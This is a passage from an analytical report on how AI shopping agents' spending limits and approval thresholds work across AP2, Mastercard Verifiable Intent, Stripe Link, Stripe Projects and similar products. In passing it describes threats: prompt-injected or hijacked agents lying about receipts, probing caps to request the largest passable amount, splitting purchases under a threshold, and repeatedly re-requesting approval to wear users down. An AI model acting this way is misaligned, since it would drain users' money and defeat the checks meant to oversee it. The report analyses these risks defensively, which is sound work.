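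4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this exact purchase, using its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details, such as a digital wallet. If the payment meets her conditions, the credential provider issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop, which compares the basket with her conditions and starts the payment.
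7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase, and the issuer decides whether to accept the payment.

Signed receipts then tell the agent, the credential provider and, where there is one, the card network what happened.

A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't spend with them, because they contain the agent's public key and only someone with the matching private key can sign a valid closed mandate. The closed mandates also contain short codes called hashes, one computed from the open mandate and another from the shop's record of the basket. If anyone alters the basket or the price afterwards, the hashes no longer match.

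Either the user or the company that provides the agent can sign the open mandate. In the first arrangement, the user's wallet signs with a digital credential from an issuer that the shop and the credential provider trust. In the second, the company signs with its own key after the user approves the mandate on the company's screen, and it must keep that key out of the agent's reach. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but everyone who checks the mandate has to trust the company's claim that the user approved it.

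AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage. Ordinary code must check those limits, even at a company that uses a language model for everything else.

### The conditions and how software tests them

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines most of the conditions that concern money. The last row of this table comes from the checkout mandate.

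| Condition | What must be true of the purchase |
| --- | --- |
| Amount range | The payment is no more than the maximum and no less than any minimum, in the stated currency |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate add up to no more than the total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within any limit |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the user's list |
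| Execution date | The payment falls between two dates |
| Expiry | The mandate is still valid |
| Line items | The basket contains acceptable items in the right quantities and nothing else |

The amount range caps a single purchase, and the budget caps a series of purchases. Other conditions limit the payment to certain cards or accounts, or tie it to a particular checkout mandate. If a company's software doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat the condition as failed, so a company with outdated software can't approve a payment by ignoring that condition.

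The line-items condition could catch an error that a spending cap can't. In the earlier case, an agent paid $95 for size 41 shoes when the user wanted size 39. A $100 cap would allow that purchase, but if the mandate listed only the product code for size 39, the shop would have to reject the basket. The rule against extra items would also block a basket to which the shop had added an insurance policy.

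This only works when the agent knows the product code in advance. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol can enforce the $1,000 limit, but it has no condition for "close". If the ticket seller publishes codes for its seating areas, the agent could list the acceptable ones, and the user would have to check that the list matched what she meant.

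### A $200 maximum and a $199 purchase

The payment in the example passes because it meets every condition. It is for 19,900 cents, below the maximum of 20,000 cents, and both mandates are in US dollars. The shop is on the list, and the agent signs within the hour for which the mandate is valid.

A $199 purchase is only $1 below the mandate's $200 maximum. The amount range applies to the whole payment, so a $5 delivery charge would bring the total to $204 and make it fail. Sales tax of 8% would bring it to $214.92. A price of €150 would also fail, because the range is in dollars.

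The same rule settles whether "below $100" in the earlier shoe example included delivery. Under AP2, the software checks the total against the limit, whatever the user had in mind. She may not know this when she approves the mandate, so the trusted surface should display "$100 including delivery and tax".

The one-hour expiry suits a ticket sale but not an agent that waits days for a price to fall. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. If the user gives an instruction on Monday and the price drops on Wednesday, the mandate has to last at least two days, and a hijacked agent would have that long to misuse it.

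### A $1,000 budget and three purchases

Suppose a user wants to furnish a home office and signs a mandate with a $1,000 budget.

| Purchase | Amount | Total before it | Total including it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk | $450 | $0 | $450 | Passes |
| Chair | $350 | $450 | $800 | Passes |
| Lamp | $250 | $800 | $1,050 | Fails |

The total stays at $800 after the lamp purchase fails, so the agent could still buy a lamp for $200. The rule clearly includes the current payment, which avoids the dispute about the word "previous" in the EU's low-value exemption. The recurrence rule is less clear. It requires the maximum number of payments to be at least the "current occurrences". With a maximum of 12, this allows 12 payments if the count includes the current one, but 13 if it doesn't.

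A budget also lasts for the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each month. Adding a monthly recurrence condition doesn't change this, because that condition sets how far apart the payments must be. To limit its spending on dog food, ink and shoes to €300 a month, the household would need a mandate with on-demand recurrence, a €300 budget and a one-month expiry, and would have to sign a new one every month. As with the bank counters, the household gets a new allowance only by authenticating again.

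AP2 requires somebody to track what the agent has spent against a budget, but it doesn't specify who. The agent could do it, since it stores its receipts, but a hijacked agent could lie about them. The natural choice is the credential provider or, where there is one, the card network, because both must check every condition in the payment mandate and both receive payment receipts.

The total spent under a mandate could be miscounted if no single company sees every payment. A mandate may allow several cards or accounts, and different companies may hold them. If two wallets kept separate totals, each could approve $1,000 of spending under the same $1,000 budget. A user who wants a firm budget should probably allow only one card.

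Simultaneous purchases cause another problem. Suppose the agent has spent $800 and submits two $150 purchases at the same moment. If the credential provider checks both before it records either, each appears to bring the total to $950. Both pass, and the real total is $1,100. The provider can avoid this by reserving the money when it checks a payment and releasing it if the payment fails. goodmeta, a small software project for checking agents' mandates, describes a service that places this kind of hold on a budget.

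To prevent double spending, AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the agent has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Read literally, this would stop the agent from buying the chair after it had bought the desk, and no budget could cover more than one purchase. AP2 is presumably meant to allow an exception for recurring mandates, because it says elsewhere that a successful purchase "often" rules out further use, which implies that sometimes it doesn't. Version 0.2 seems well worked out for single purchases but not yet for a series.

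### Dollars or cents?

The AP2 specification could also lead readers to confuse cents with dollars. It defines the maximum in the amount range as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker example correctly uses 20000 for $200. But the short example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50 and a minimum of 10.00, which look like dollars. The specification doesn't state a unit for the budget, and the budget example is 1000.00. These inconsistencies were still on the page in late August 2026.

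A developer who copied the wrong example could produce a limit that was too low or too high by a factor of 100.

| What the mandate contains | What the writer meant | How other software reads it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of 200 | $200 | 200 cents, or $2 | Refuses almost every purchase |
| Maximum of 20000 | $200 | $20,000 | Allows purchases far over the limit |
| Budget of 1000.00 | $1,000 | 1,000 cents, or $10 | Refuses the desk |
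| Budget of 100000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | Allows 100 times the intended total |

A limit that is too low would be annoying, but someone would notice it quickly. A limit that is too high could go unnoticed for months, because ordinary purchases would still go through. The signature proves that nobody has changed the number 20000, but not whether it means dollars or cents. The user might not notice the error, because the trusted surface could correctly show her "$200" while the credential provider's software read the same number as $20,000.

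The closed payment mandate already records each amount as a whole number of minor units, such as cents, with its currency. AP2 could fix the problem by using that format for every limit and correcting the examples.

### When a limit leads to a question

The $200 maximum is a spending cap, but it can also work as an approval threshold, depending on which error message the agent receives. Suppose delivery brings the sneakers' total to $204.

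| Error returned | What happens next | How the $200 works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Invalid mandate" | The attempt ends | As a spending cap |
| "Unresolved constraint" | The user may return and approve the exact purchase | As an approval threshold |

After an "unresolved constraint" error, the purchase can become a human-present one. The trusted surface shows the user the sneakers and the $204 total, and she signs closed mandates for that purchase only. Her earlier maximum no longer matters because she has seen the actual price.

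AP2 doesn't make it entirely clear which error a $204 payment should receive. "Invalid mandate" seems to fit, since it covers a mandate that fails to approve the requested action. "Unresolved constraint" covers cases where the software doesn't recognise a condition or can't verify that the purchase meets it. Software can easily check that $204 is more than $200, but a developer who preferred to ask the user could read the second definition broadly. Two wallets might therefore treat the same mandate differently, and the user couldn't tell from what she signed whether $200 was a cap or a threshold. AP2 also makes the return to the user optional.

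AP2's amount range can't express both the $80 threshold and the $100 cap in the earlier shoe example, because it has only one maximum. The user could set that maximum at $80, choose a wallet that asks her about anything higher, and rely on a separate $100 limit at her card issuer. A new kind of condition, such as "ask above $80", would be neater. AP2 lets developers add conditions if they define a name, the data and the test. Software that didn't recognise the new condition would have to treat it as failed and could return "unresolved constraint", so the user might be asked about a $10 purchase, which is irritating but the safer way for the system to fail.

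Merchants and issuers can also demand confirmation even when a purchase is within the user's limits. A ticket seller might ask if it can't tell whether row 20 counts as "close to the main stage". But asking risks losing the sale, so a merchant may not ask unless it expects to pay for a later dispute. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but does not determine who bears the loss.

AP2 gives the issuer some help deciding whether to require a 3-D Secure challenge. The payment message can carry a signal that an agent is involved, and the payment mandate can include risk data that the trusted surface collected when the user signed. But if the user signed on Monday and the agent pays on Wednesday, Monday's data about the user's phone is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong since.

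Even if a mandate sets a $200 maximum, the user may still be asked to confirm a purchase within that limit, just as a bank may still ask a customer to authenticate a payment that qualifies for an EU exemption.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to be compatible with AP2, and Mastercard introduced it in March 2026. The 0.1 draft, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), has one mode for when the human is present and another for when the human is not.

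| | Immediate mode | Autonomous mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user approves | The exact basket and payment | Conditions for a later purchase |
| Mastercard's example | Three tennis balls for $5.99 | A racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse |
| How long her approval lasts | About 15 minutes | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |

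The format works in layers, each signed with a key that the layer before it names. A credential provider gives the user a credential that is tied to her device and valid for about a year. She signs her approval with the key on that device. In autonomous mode, the approval names the agent's key, and the agent uses that key to sign the final purchase. The agent's signature is valid for about five minutes and has two parts, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the basket for the merchant.

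The lifetimes limit how long a mistake or a theft can do harm. The longest matters most, because an agent with a 30-day approval can spend for a month without involving its user. AP2 has no fixed maximum lifetime, and one of its examples allows 12 monthly payments, spread over about 11 months. Under Mastercard's figures, the user would have to renew approval many times in that period. Renewing protects her if she has forgotten about the agent, but it also adds routine requests that she might approve without reading.

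Verifiable Intent covers limits similar to AP2's, including amount ranges, budgets, recurrence and permitted merchants. Mastercard says software can enforce the amount, payee and merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are included as context. If the user wanted size 39 shoes and the agent bought size 41, the record might help the user in a later dispute, but it wouldn't stop the purchase unless the list of permitted items identified the exact size.

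The draft does not cover dispute resolution or compliance with laws such as PSD2. Immediate mode looks easier to reconcile with dynamic linking than autonomous mode, which has the same difficulty as an open mandate in AP2.

It also leaves the decision to ask partly with the merchant. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that merchants can assess whether they need additional confirmation for more autonomous purchases. The article doesn't suggest an amount above which they should ask.

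### Who writes the number?

Both formats provide a place for a spending limit and a way to enforce it, but neither specifies how to choose the amount. AP2 has no default maximum and no upper bound. Conditions are optional, including the amount range, so a user could apparently sign a mandate that restricts the agent to one shop but lets it spend any sum there. EU law goes much further in setting the amounts for banks.

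AP2 advises that a mandate should last no longer than the task requires, and its maximum could likewise be no higher than the task requires. For sneakers with a known price of $199, that means $199 plus tax and delivery. This rule helps less with groceries, whose prices vary from week to week, and hardly at all when a user asks for "a decent pair of running shoes".

In that last case, the agent has to propose an amount, because AP2 makes it responsible for drafting the mandate. The specification leaves open how it should do this. If the agent writes $300, the trusted surface will show $300 and every later check will enforce it. The user can object, but she may have no figure in mind. The company that builds the agent can therefore influence users' spending limits through the amounts the agent suggests.

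## Who sets the amount in the agent payment products now on sale?

In the best-documented product on the market, the agent proposes the amount, but the user has to approve it with a fingerprint or face scan every time. Several other products also require approval for every purchase, so they don't need a threshold. Few firms publish a default amount for agents that can spend without asking, and those that do give little or no explanation for it.

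### Link asks about every purchase

In April 2026, Stripe opened Link, its digital wallet for saved cards and bank accounts, to AI agents. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 200 agents were using Link by mid-October, up from about 70 in September. They include Muse, Meta's personal assistant. Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reports that purchases by agents through Link grew 38-fold in a month, but Stripe hasn't published the number of purchases, so the growth may have started from a very small number.

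A purchase works as follows.

1. The agent finds the item, goes to the checkout and sends Link a "spend request" with a maximum amount.
2. The user approves or refuses the request in the Link app or on its website.
3. If she approves, Link puts a hold on her card for that amount and gives the agent a one-time card number or a payment token.
4. The agent pays, and Link charges her the final cost.

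Link requires biometric approval for every purchase, whatever the amount, so its approval threshold is zero. It doesn't accept a password, so that only a human can approve.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* also requires the agent to describe the purchase in at least 100 characters, and the user reads this description when deciding whether to approve. Stripe tells developers to name the item, the seller and the reason for the purchase. But software can check a description's length much more easily than its usefulness. In Stripe's example of an agent buying a book, the sentence that names the book and the shop has only about 50 characters. A second sentence says that the user started the purchase through a shopping assistant, which takes the description past the minimum but doesn't help her much.

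An itemised list is optional, so an agent could describe a pair of shoes at length and leave out the size. Link treats the user's approval as covering only the amount. It holds her responsible for what the agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it showed her.

The approved amount caps that purchase. If the agent requests $95 for the shoes and the checkout then adds $9 for delivery, the agent must update the request to $104 and get fresh approval. It can do this only before it has used the card. Link may be unable to raise the amount, in which case the request stays open at $95.

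A developer can avoid the second question by having the agent request $110 at the start, since Link allows the final charge to be lower. The user would then approve $15 more than the known price. Some margin is reasonable when a shop doesn't show its delivery charge until the last step, but Stripe doesn't publish guidance on how much to add.

Stripe tells developers that if the user refuses a request, the agent should inform her and not retry without creating a new one. Its instructions don't include a limit on new requests. An agent that kept creating them could wear her down, as the attacker wore down the Uber contractor.

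A user's card issuer can require a 3-D Secure challenge after she has approved the request in Link. She would then have to confirm the same purchase twice, first because Link requires approval for every request and then because her bank considers the payment risky.

### Thirty minutes or ten?

Link's instructions for making a purchase allow 30 minutes to respond to a request, but according to its answer about missed notifications, the request expires after 10 minutes.

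The developer documentation probably explains the difference. The customer has 30 minutes to respond, but the agent's software stops checking for an answer after ten minutes unless the developer changes the setting. Stripe's sample command has the same ten-minute limit, checking every two seconds for up to 300 attempts.

If a user approves a purchase after 12 minutes, the approval may still be valid even though the agent has stopped waiting for it. The purchase might not go through, and the open request can block the agent from making another request. Developers could fix this by setting the agent to wait the full 30 minutes, but neither waiting period would help a user who is asleep when the price drops.

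### Stripe's own caps

Besides asking the user, Stripe limits how much an agent can spend per transaction, per day and per 30 days. Its documentation gives no figures for these caps, and some users may have no cap for a particular period. Link says the limit can depend on the user's purchase behaviour and on the agent, resets daily, and can't be increased.

With all three caps in force, the largest purchase an agent can make is:

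**the smallest of the per-transaction limit, the amount left for the day and the amount left for the 30 days**

Suppose the caps, using invented figures, are $500 per transaction, $800 a day and $2,000 in 30 days. The user's agent spends $800 on Monday and $800 on Tuesday. On Wednesday the daily allowance is back to $800, but only $400 remains for the 30 days. The agent can't buy a $450 desk even if the user approves it, so Link's statement that the limit resets daily would mislead the user.

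The caps vary with behaviour, so Stripe seems to set them according to risk, much as banks do under the TRA exemption. But banks have to meet published fraud rates to qualify for their limits, while Stripe publishes neither its criteria nor its reasons for the amounts.

An agent can look up each cap and how much of it remains. Stripe provides this so that an agent doesn't ask the user to approve a payment that would fail anyway. But a hijacked agent could use the same information to request the largest amount that would pass, whereas a thief with a stolen card usually has to guess the bank's private velocity limits. This matters less while a person approves every purchase than it would if users could approve a budget.

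### Can a Link user approve a budget instead?

When Stripe launched agent payments in Link, users could not set an amount below which an agent could spend without asking. Hill, who runs Link's consumer product, wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that the user had to review each request, and that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without additional approval.

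Link now advertises the option to "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest" in *Give your agent a wallet you control*. But Exame reported on 19 October that each purchase still needed approval and that Link was presenting budgets as a future feature.

It is possible that Stripe launched budgets after that article. The product page lists Anthropic among the companies whose agents use Link, while Konrad wrote on 18 October that Anthropic wasn't yet using it for agents' purchases. This suggests that Link has updated the page since then. But the rest of the evidence points the other way:

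- Link's FAQ still requires biometric approval for every purchase. It also lists five countries where the wallet is available, compared with only the US on the product page, so it may be the more recent of the two.
- Stripe's developer instructions treat each spend request as one intended purchase, and they don't explain how to create a budget.
- The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that the owner must approve each purchase in Claude Duet, Anthropic's new application for small businesses.

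In November 2026, ordinary Link purchases most likely still need individual approval. Budget approval may be available to some users, but Stripe hasn't documented how it works or announced a general launch.

Muse purchases follow the same pattern. Stripe says users approve each transaction's total in the chat. When a shop doesn't accept Link, Muse gets a single-use card limited to the approved purchase.

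Stripe has also begun to let selected US users deposit money for purchases by Instinct, an AI shopping service. Stripe converts the deposit into the stablecoin USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, and pays shops by card, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*. A user who deposits $200 can presumably lose no more than $200 from that balance. But the deposit doesn't determine whether Instinct has to ask before spending it, and BTC-ECHO doesn't report that Stripe has dropped the approval step.

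Businesses get more choice. Stripe Treasury for agents lets a company's agent pay invoices and move money between accounts. According to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, the company decides when moving money requires human approval. At launch, Stripe promised to add spending limits within weeks. One early customer, the founder and only employee of the children's platform Kubrio, chose a threshold of zero. He plans to let his agent pay contractors but will approve every payment himself, even though he could let small ones through.

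### Stripe Projects: $100 a month for each provider

Stripe takes a very different approach for software developers. Stripe Projects lets a coding agent open accounts with cloud companies, buy their services and put an application online. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and sells domain names, designed the underlying protocol with Stripe and announced its part on 30 April (Cloudflare, 2026).

Stripe sends the provider a payment token and by default limits the agent to $100 a month with any one provider. The developer may still have to accept terms of service or add a card, but after that the agent can buy a domain name without asking the developer to approve the price.

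Cloudflare presents the $100 cap as protection against an agent that "starts buying dozens of domains". At $10 a domain, the cap would stop the agent after ten. Neither Cloudflare nor Stripe appears to have published a reason for choosing that amount.

The cap applies to each provider separately, and Cloudflare doesn't mention an overall limit. The developer's maximum exposure under the default is therefore:

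**$100 × number of providers × number of months**

| Providers the agent uses | Exposure in one month | Exposure in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 | $1,200 |
| 5 | $500 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $24,000 |

The developer may not know which row applies to her. The agent chooses services from a catalogue that Cloudflare calls "long and growing", and it can open an account with a new provider when it decides it needs one. So the agent can raise its total budget by spreading purchases across providers, even though it can't raise the cap for any single provider. An agent stuck on a difficult task might do this without bad intent, for instance by trying a fifth database company after four had failed.

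The exposure could also build up faster than the table implies. If the cap resets on the first of each month, an agent using ten providers could spend $1,000 on 31 May and another $1,000 on 1 June. Cloudflare doesn't specify whether the period is a calendar month or a rolling one.

It is also unclear what happens when a bill grows after the purchase. A domain has a fixed price, but many cloud services charge for use. Suppose an application becomes popular and runs up $250 of usage at one provider. A cap can block a payment above $100, but the developer might still owe the other $150 for service already supplied, unless the provider cut the application off at $100.

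Cloudflare suggests that developers set budget alerts on their accounts when they are ready to raise the limit. An alert is much weaker than a cap because it only notifies the developer, who then has to stop the spending herself.

Stripe requires a fingerprint when a Link agent buys $3 of batteries but lets a Projects agent spend $95 on hosting without one. Two differences could justify the different thresholds, though Stripe hasn't given them as its reasons. A Link agent can shop at most websites, including fake ones, while a Projects agent buys from a catalogue of known providers, which works rather like a bank's list of trusted payees. Developers may also object more to interruptions, since a coding agent can make many small purchases in one task.

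### Card networks and payment tokens

Visa and Mastercard announced agent payment programmes in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both let cardholders control what an agent may spend. Neither network appears to publish a default amount.

In Visa's headphones example for ChatGPT, the customer sets the $150 limit when she says what she wants. Visa's network can help enforce that limit. The company that builds the agent has to turn her words into an instruction and decide whether to ask her again before paying. The issuer can still refuse the payment under its own limits, which may be lower than $150 for that customer on that day.

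ChatGPT Wallet asks about every purchase, so its threshold is also zero. If OpenAI carries out its plan to let users delegate routine purchases, someone will have to choose the amount above which it must ask.

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, the spending limit comes from the checkout total. An AI application can pass a shop a payment token that has a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time, and works only for the named merchant and checkout. If the user approves a $104 basket, the application can issue a token for $104, and an attempt to charge $120 should fail. Because the maximum comes from a purchase the user has already seen, the protocol doesn't need a default limit and offers little help with choosing a limit in advance.

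### Google asks at the target price, and Amazon buys

Google and Amazon both introduced shopping features in November 2025 that wait for a price to fall. Setup looks similar in both, but they treat the user's target price differently.

In Google's version at launch, a shopper tracks a product, chooses details such as size and colour, and sets the amount she wants to spend. When the price falls to that amount or below, Google notifies her and offers to buy the item from participating shops. She must confirm the purchase and delivery details before Google buys it. The target price determines when Google notifies her, but the approval threshold is still zero because she must approve a purchase of any amount.

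A customer using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can set a target price for an item. When the item's price reaches the target, Amazon orders it with the customer's default card and address, without asking again. Amazon then notifies the customer, who can cancel free of charge within 24 hours.

In the earlier shoe example, the price fell to $95 at 3 a.m. on Wednesday. Amazon would have bought the shoes, while Google would have sent a notification that the user might not see before the price rose again. But a user who had found another pair on Tuesday would have to notice Amazon's message and cancel the order.

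Amazon is better placed than most companies to let its agent buy without asking first. The customer picks a particular listing on Amazon's own site, so the agent has little room to choose the wrong product or a fake shop. Amazon also controls the order and can cancel it before dispatch. The provider of a general shopping agent would find it much harder to promise free cancellation on a purchase from an unfamiliar website.

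### Stablecoin wallets and an Indian mandate

Software can send tiny amounts of a stablecoin such as USDC, which suits agents that pay for data or computing one request at a time.

Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, created the x402 protocol for agent payments. The first version of its x402-fetch library, which developers add to an agent's software, refused any payment above 0.10 USDC (about ten cents) by default, but developers could set a higher maximum. The default seems sensible for a protocol designed for very small payments, though Coinbase doesn't appear to have published a reason for it.

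This default limits each payment but has no counter like the one in the EU's low-value exemption. An agent could make 1,000 ten-cent payments in an afternoon, spending $100, without breaking the rule. Coinbase's later wallets for agents offer a cap per session as well as per transaction. If a developer uses only the per-payment default, only the wallet's balance limits the total.

In India, the law sets one of the thresholds. Users must authenticate most e-mandate payments above 15,000 rupees, which is less than $200. The 5,000-rupee gold purchase on Gullak is too small to trigger this rule.

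If the user set a maximum of 20,000 rupees, a payment of 12,000 could go through without authentication, one of 18,000 would need it, and one of 22,000 would fail. The Reserve Bank of India chose the authentication threshold for recurring payments in general rather than for AI agents, and it is the same for every user.

### The amounts compared

The table shows the amounts that control spending in each product. A default of "$0" means the agent has to ask about every purchase.

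| Product | Who chooses the amount | Default | Period | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link agent wallet: approval | Agent proposes, user approves | $0 threshold | Each purchase | User must approve the new total |
| Link agent wallet: Stripe's caps | Stripe | Not published | Transaction, day and 30 days | No purchase |
| Stripe Projects | Stripe | $100 cap per provider | Month | No further spending unless the cap is higher |
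| Stripe Treasury for agents | Business | No published amount | Not specified | Human approval |
| ChatGPT Wallet | User approves the total | $0 threshold | Each purchase | User approves every purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | AI application, from the checkout total | None | One purchase, until expiry | Payment fails |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | User or agent developer, within the issuer's limits | None known | Varies | Refusal or a request for approval |
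| Mastercard Agent Pay | User or agent developer, within the issuer's limits | None known | Varies | Refusal or a request for approval |
| Google price tracking, at launch | User sets the target price | $0 threshold | One purchase | Google keeps tracking |
| Amazon auto-buy | User sets the target price | None | One purchase | Amazon keeps waiting |
| x402-fetch, first version | Agent developer | 0.10 USDC cap | Each payment | Software refuses |
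| Indian e-mandate | User sets the cap, central bank the threshold | 15,000-rupee threshold for most payments | Each payment | Authentication above the threshold, refusal above the cap |

Users have the most say over single purchases. They name the price of a pair of headphones or approve the total at checkout, and they usually have some idea what the item should cost. Firms have more influence over limits on total spending in a period, for which users may have no figure in mind. Developers who have never let an agent buy cloud services have little basis for rejecting a default limit of $100 a month, and many will probably keep it.

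The defaults also cover very different purchases. Ten cents may be generous for one request to a weather service, and $100 may be too little for a month of hosting, so averaging them or treating $100 as an industry standard for shopping would be a mistake.

### What firms promise when the agent gets it wrong

A generous refund policy could make a high threshold safer by letting users reverse bad purchases instead of having to prevent them, but the firms promise less than that.

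Link offers free protection on eligible purchases through an insurance partner, Cover Genius. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* lists the maximum for each claim.

| Protection | Maximum per claim | Where it may apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | Eligible Link purchases, including through Muse |
| No-fee returns | $250 | Eligible Link purchases, including through Muse |
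| Price protection | $500 | Eligible Link purchases, including through Muse |
| Refund guarantee | $1,000 | Purchases through Muse |

The refund guarantee sounds closest to insurance against an agent's mistakes, but Link's list doesn't specify whether it covers them. According to Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*, the guarantee excludes damaged or defective goods, which suggests that it is mainly for items in good condition that the customer wants to return. It also excludes used and refurbished goods, personalised items, professional services, and anything for commercial use.

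Suppose a user wanted size 39 shoes and Muse buys a new $95 pair in size 41. New shoes aren't on the list of exclusions, so the user may have a claim, and the no-fee returns protection may help with the postage. If Muse bought a refurbished phone instead of a new one, the refund guarantee wouldn't apply. For a $1,400 item, even a successful claim would leave the user $400 short.

Link generally directs users to the company that runs the agent when the agent makes an error. If the agent chose the wrong product, Link suggests contacting that company's support team or returning the item to the shop. Link handles payment problems itself, such as a duplicate charge or a charge above the approved amount. It will also review a complaint about a product or delivery if the shop doesn't respond within 48 hours.

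If the agent buys the wrong shoes, Link may respond that it charged what the user approved, and the agent's operator may not have promised to pay for the mistake.

The contract also favours Stripe. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 20 October, makes transactions by a user's agent legally binding on the user. It generally limits Stripe's liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater, subject to consumer law and any terms for the specific product. The limit would be $200 for the $95 shoes and $520 for a $520 order, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a refund.

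Stripe Projects gives developers even less protection. Stripe makes them responsible for making sure their agents are trustworthy and provides the connection to agents "as is". If an agent buys $100 of useless services from each of ten providers, the developer has to ask each provider for a refund.

Amazon's 24-hour cancellation is easier to use because the customer can cancel if she changes her mind, without showing that the agent made a mistake. It works only if she reads the notification in time, so Amazon has in effect moved her review from before the purchase to after it.

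## What does an amount threshold miss when the buyer is an agent?

The amount of a payment shows how much a thief can take, but it is a poor guide to what an agent's unwanted purchase will cost the user. A thief who spends $30 with a stolen card causes a $30 loss. If an agent spends $30 on the wrong thing, the user may be able to return it and lose only the postage, but she could also lose far more than $30 if the purchase commits her to further payments.

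### A genuine payer can still make the wrong purchase

Strong customer authentication (SCA) mainly tests whether the payer is genuine. When an agent acts on its own user's instruction, the payer is genuine even if the agent buys the wrong thing, so passing the test doesn't show that the user wants the purchase. Banks chose their thresholds to decide when to run that test, and the same amounts may not be right for deciding when an agent should check what it is buying with its user.

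Payment rules check more than identity. Dynamic linking ties an approval to one amount and one payee, and an AP2 mandate can add a budget, dates and a list of items. These protections stop a shop from charging $120 after the user approved $95, and stop an agent from sending the money to another payee. But dynamic linking only requires the bank to make the user aware of the amount and the payee, so she could approve $95 to the right shop without seeing that the shoes are size 41. A mandate can specify the size only if she or the agent thought to include it. Software can verify that the purchase met the mandate's conditions, but not that those conditions described what she wanted.

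*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that AP2's signatures let everyone verify that nobody altered the basket, but nothing in a signed basket records whether it holds the product the user wanted. The merchant writes the product description that the agent reads, and its wording can affect what the agent buys. The paper's proposed defence blocks forged commands, but it can't fully protect against a description that sways the agent without giving it a command.

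Banks already have a version of this problem when fraudsters persuade real customers to approve payments, which is where SCA is weakest. But an honest agent can cause the same kind of problem in everyday use, with no fraudster involved, by misunderstanding its user.

### Purchases that an amount misjudges

In the table, the agent asks only when a single payment is above the threshold.

| Purchase | Threshold | Does the agent ask? | Possible loss if the purchase is wrong |
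| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20-a-month subscription | $30 | No | $1,200 over five years |
| $400 refundable hotel booking | $100 | Yes | Nothing, if the user cancels in time |
| $60 non-refundable ticket | $100 | No | $60 |
| Ten purchases of $25 | $30 | No | $250 |
| $95 shoes in the wrong size | $100 | No | Return postage, or $95 if the shop refuses a return |

The subscription passes because the agent compares the threshold with one month's payment. A free trial is even harder to catch, since the price at signup is $0. The agent may not be involved in the later charges, because the merchant can bill the card under the original agreement.

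The agent could instead compare the total commitment with the threshold. A $20-a-month subscription with a 12-month minimum term commits the user to $240, so the agent would ask. If she can cancel at any time, she is committed to only $20, and the danger is that she forgets to cancel. A simple rule for open-ended subscriptions is to ask at the start, whatever the price, and again each year. Over five years, the agent would ask five times per subscription, compared with 60 if it asked before every monthly payment.

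The approval screen should also show the total. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, points out that a daily allowance in a seven-day mandate permits seven times the daily amount. A user who approves "$20 a month" for a year should likewise see "$240".

### When the user can get the money back

An amount threshold can make an agent ask about the wrong purchase. With a $100 threshold, the agent asks before booking a $400 hotel room that the user can cancel for free, but buys a $60 ticket for the wrong day without asking.

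A **refundability** condition would compare the threshold with the amount the user couldn't recover. The agent would no longer ask about the hotel, but it still wouldn't ask about the ticket, because $60 is below $100. To ask about the ticket, it would need a lower threshold for non-refundable purchases, such as $50. The user would still get one question for the two bookings, but it would be about the ticket. Under this rule, someone who buys a lot of concert tickets would get more questions, and someone who mostly buys returnable clothes would get fewer.

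A right to a refund is only useful if the user notices the mistake before the deadline, so the agent would have to record the deadline and remind her shortly before it. This adds a message, but she doesn't have to answer it. The seller also has to honour its promise. A fake shop can advertise full refunds, so the agent should ignore refund terms from sellers it has no reason to trust.

None of the AP2 conditions described earlier covers refund terms. A developer could add a condition that does, but shops would have to publish their terms in a form that software can read.

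### Ten purchases of $25

Ten $25 purchases cost $250, but none of them exceeds a $30 threshold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on step-up approval for agents, lists "threshold splitting" as an attack. Purchases can also be split innocently, when a user asks for ten small items and the agent finds each one at a different shop.

A **running total** solves this, as the legal counters do for cards. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, blocks a request when:

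**amount spent today + new amount > daily budget**

That rule is a spending cap, but the same amount would work as an approval threshold if the agent asked the user instead of blocking the payment.

The number of extra questions depends on the total allowed. Suppose the count includes the current purchase and resets whenever the user approves a purchase.

| Running total allowed without asking | When the agent asks | Extra questions |
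| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | Purchases 3, 6 and 9 | 3 |
| $100 | Purchases 5 and 10 | 2 |
| $250 | Never | 0 |

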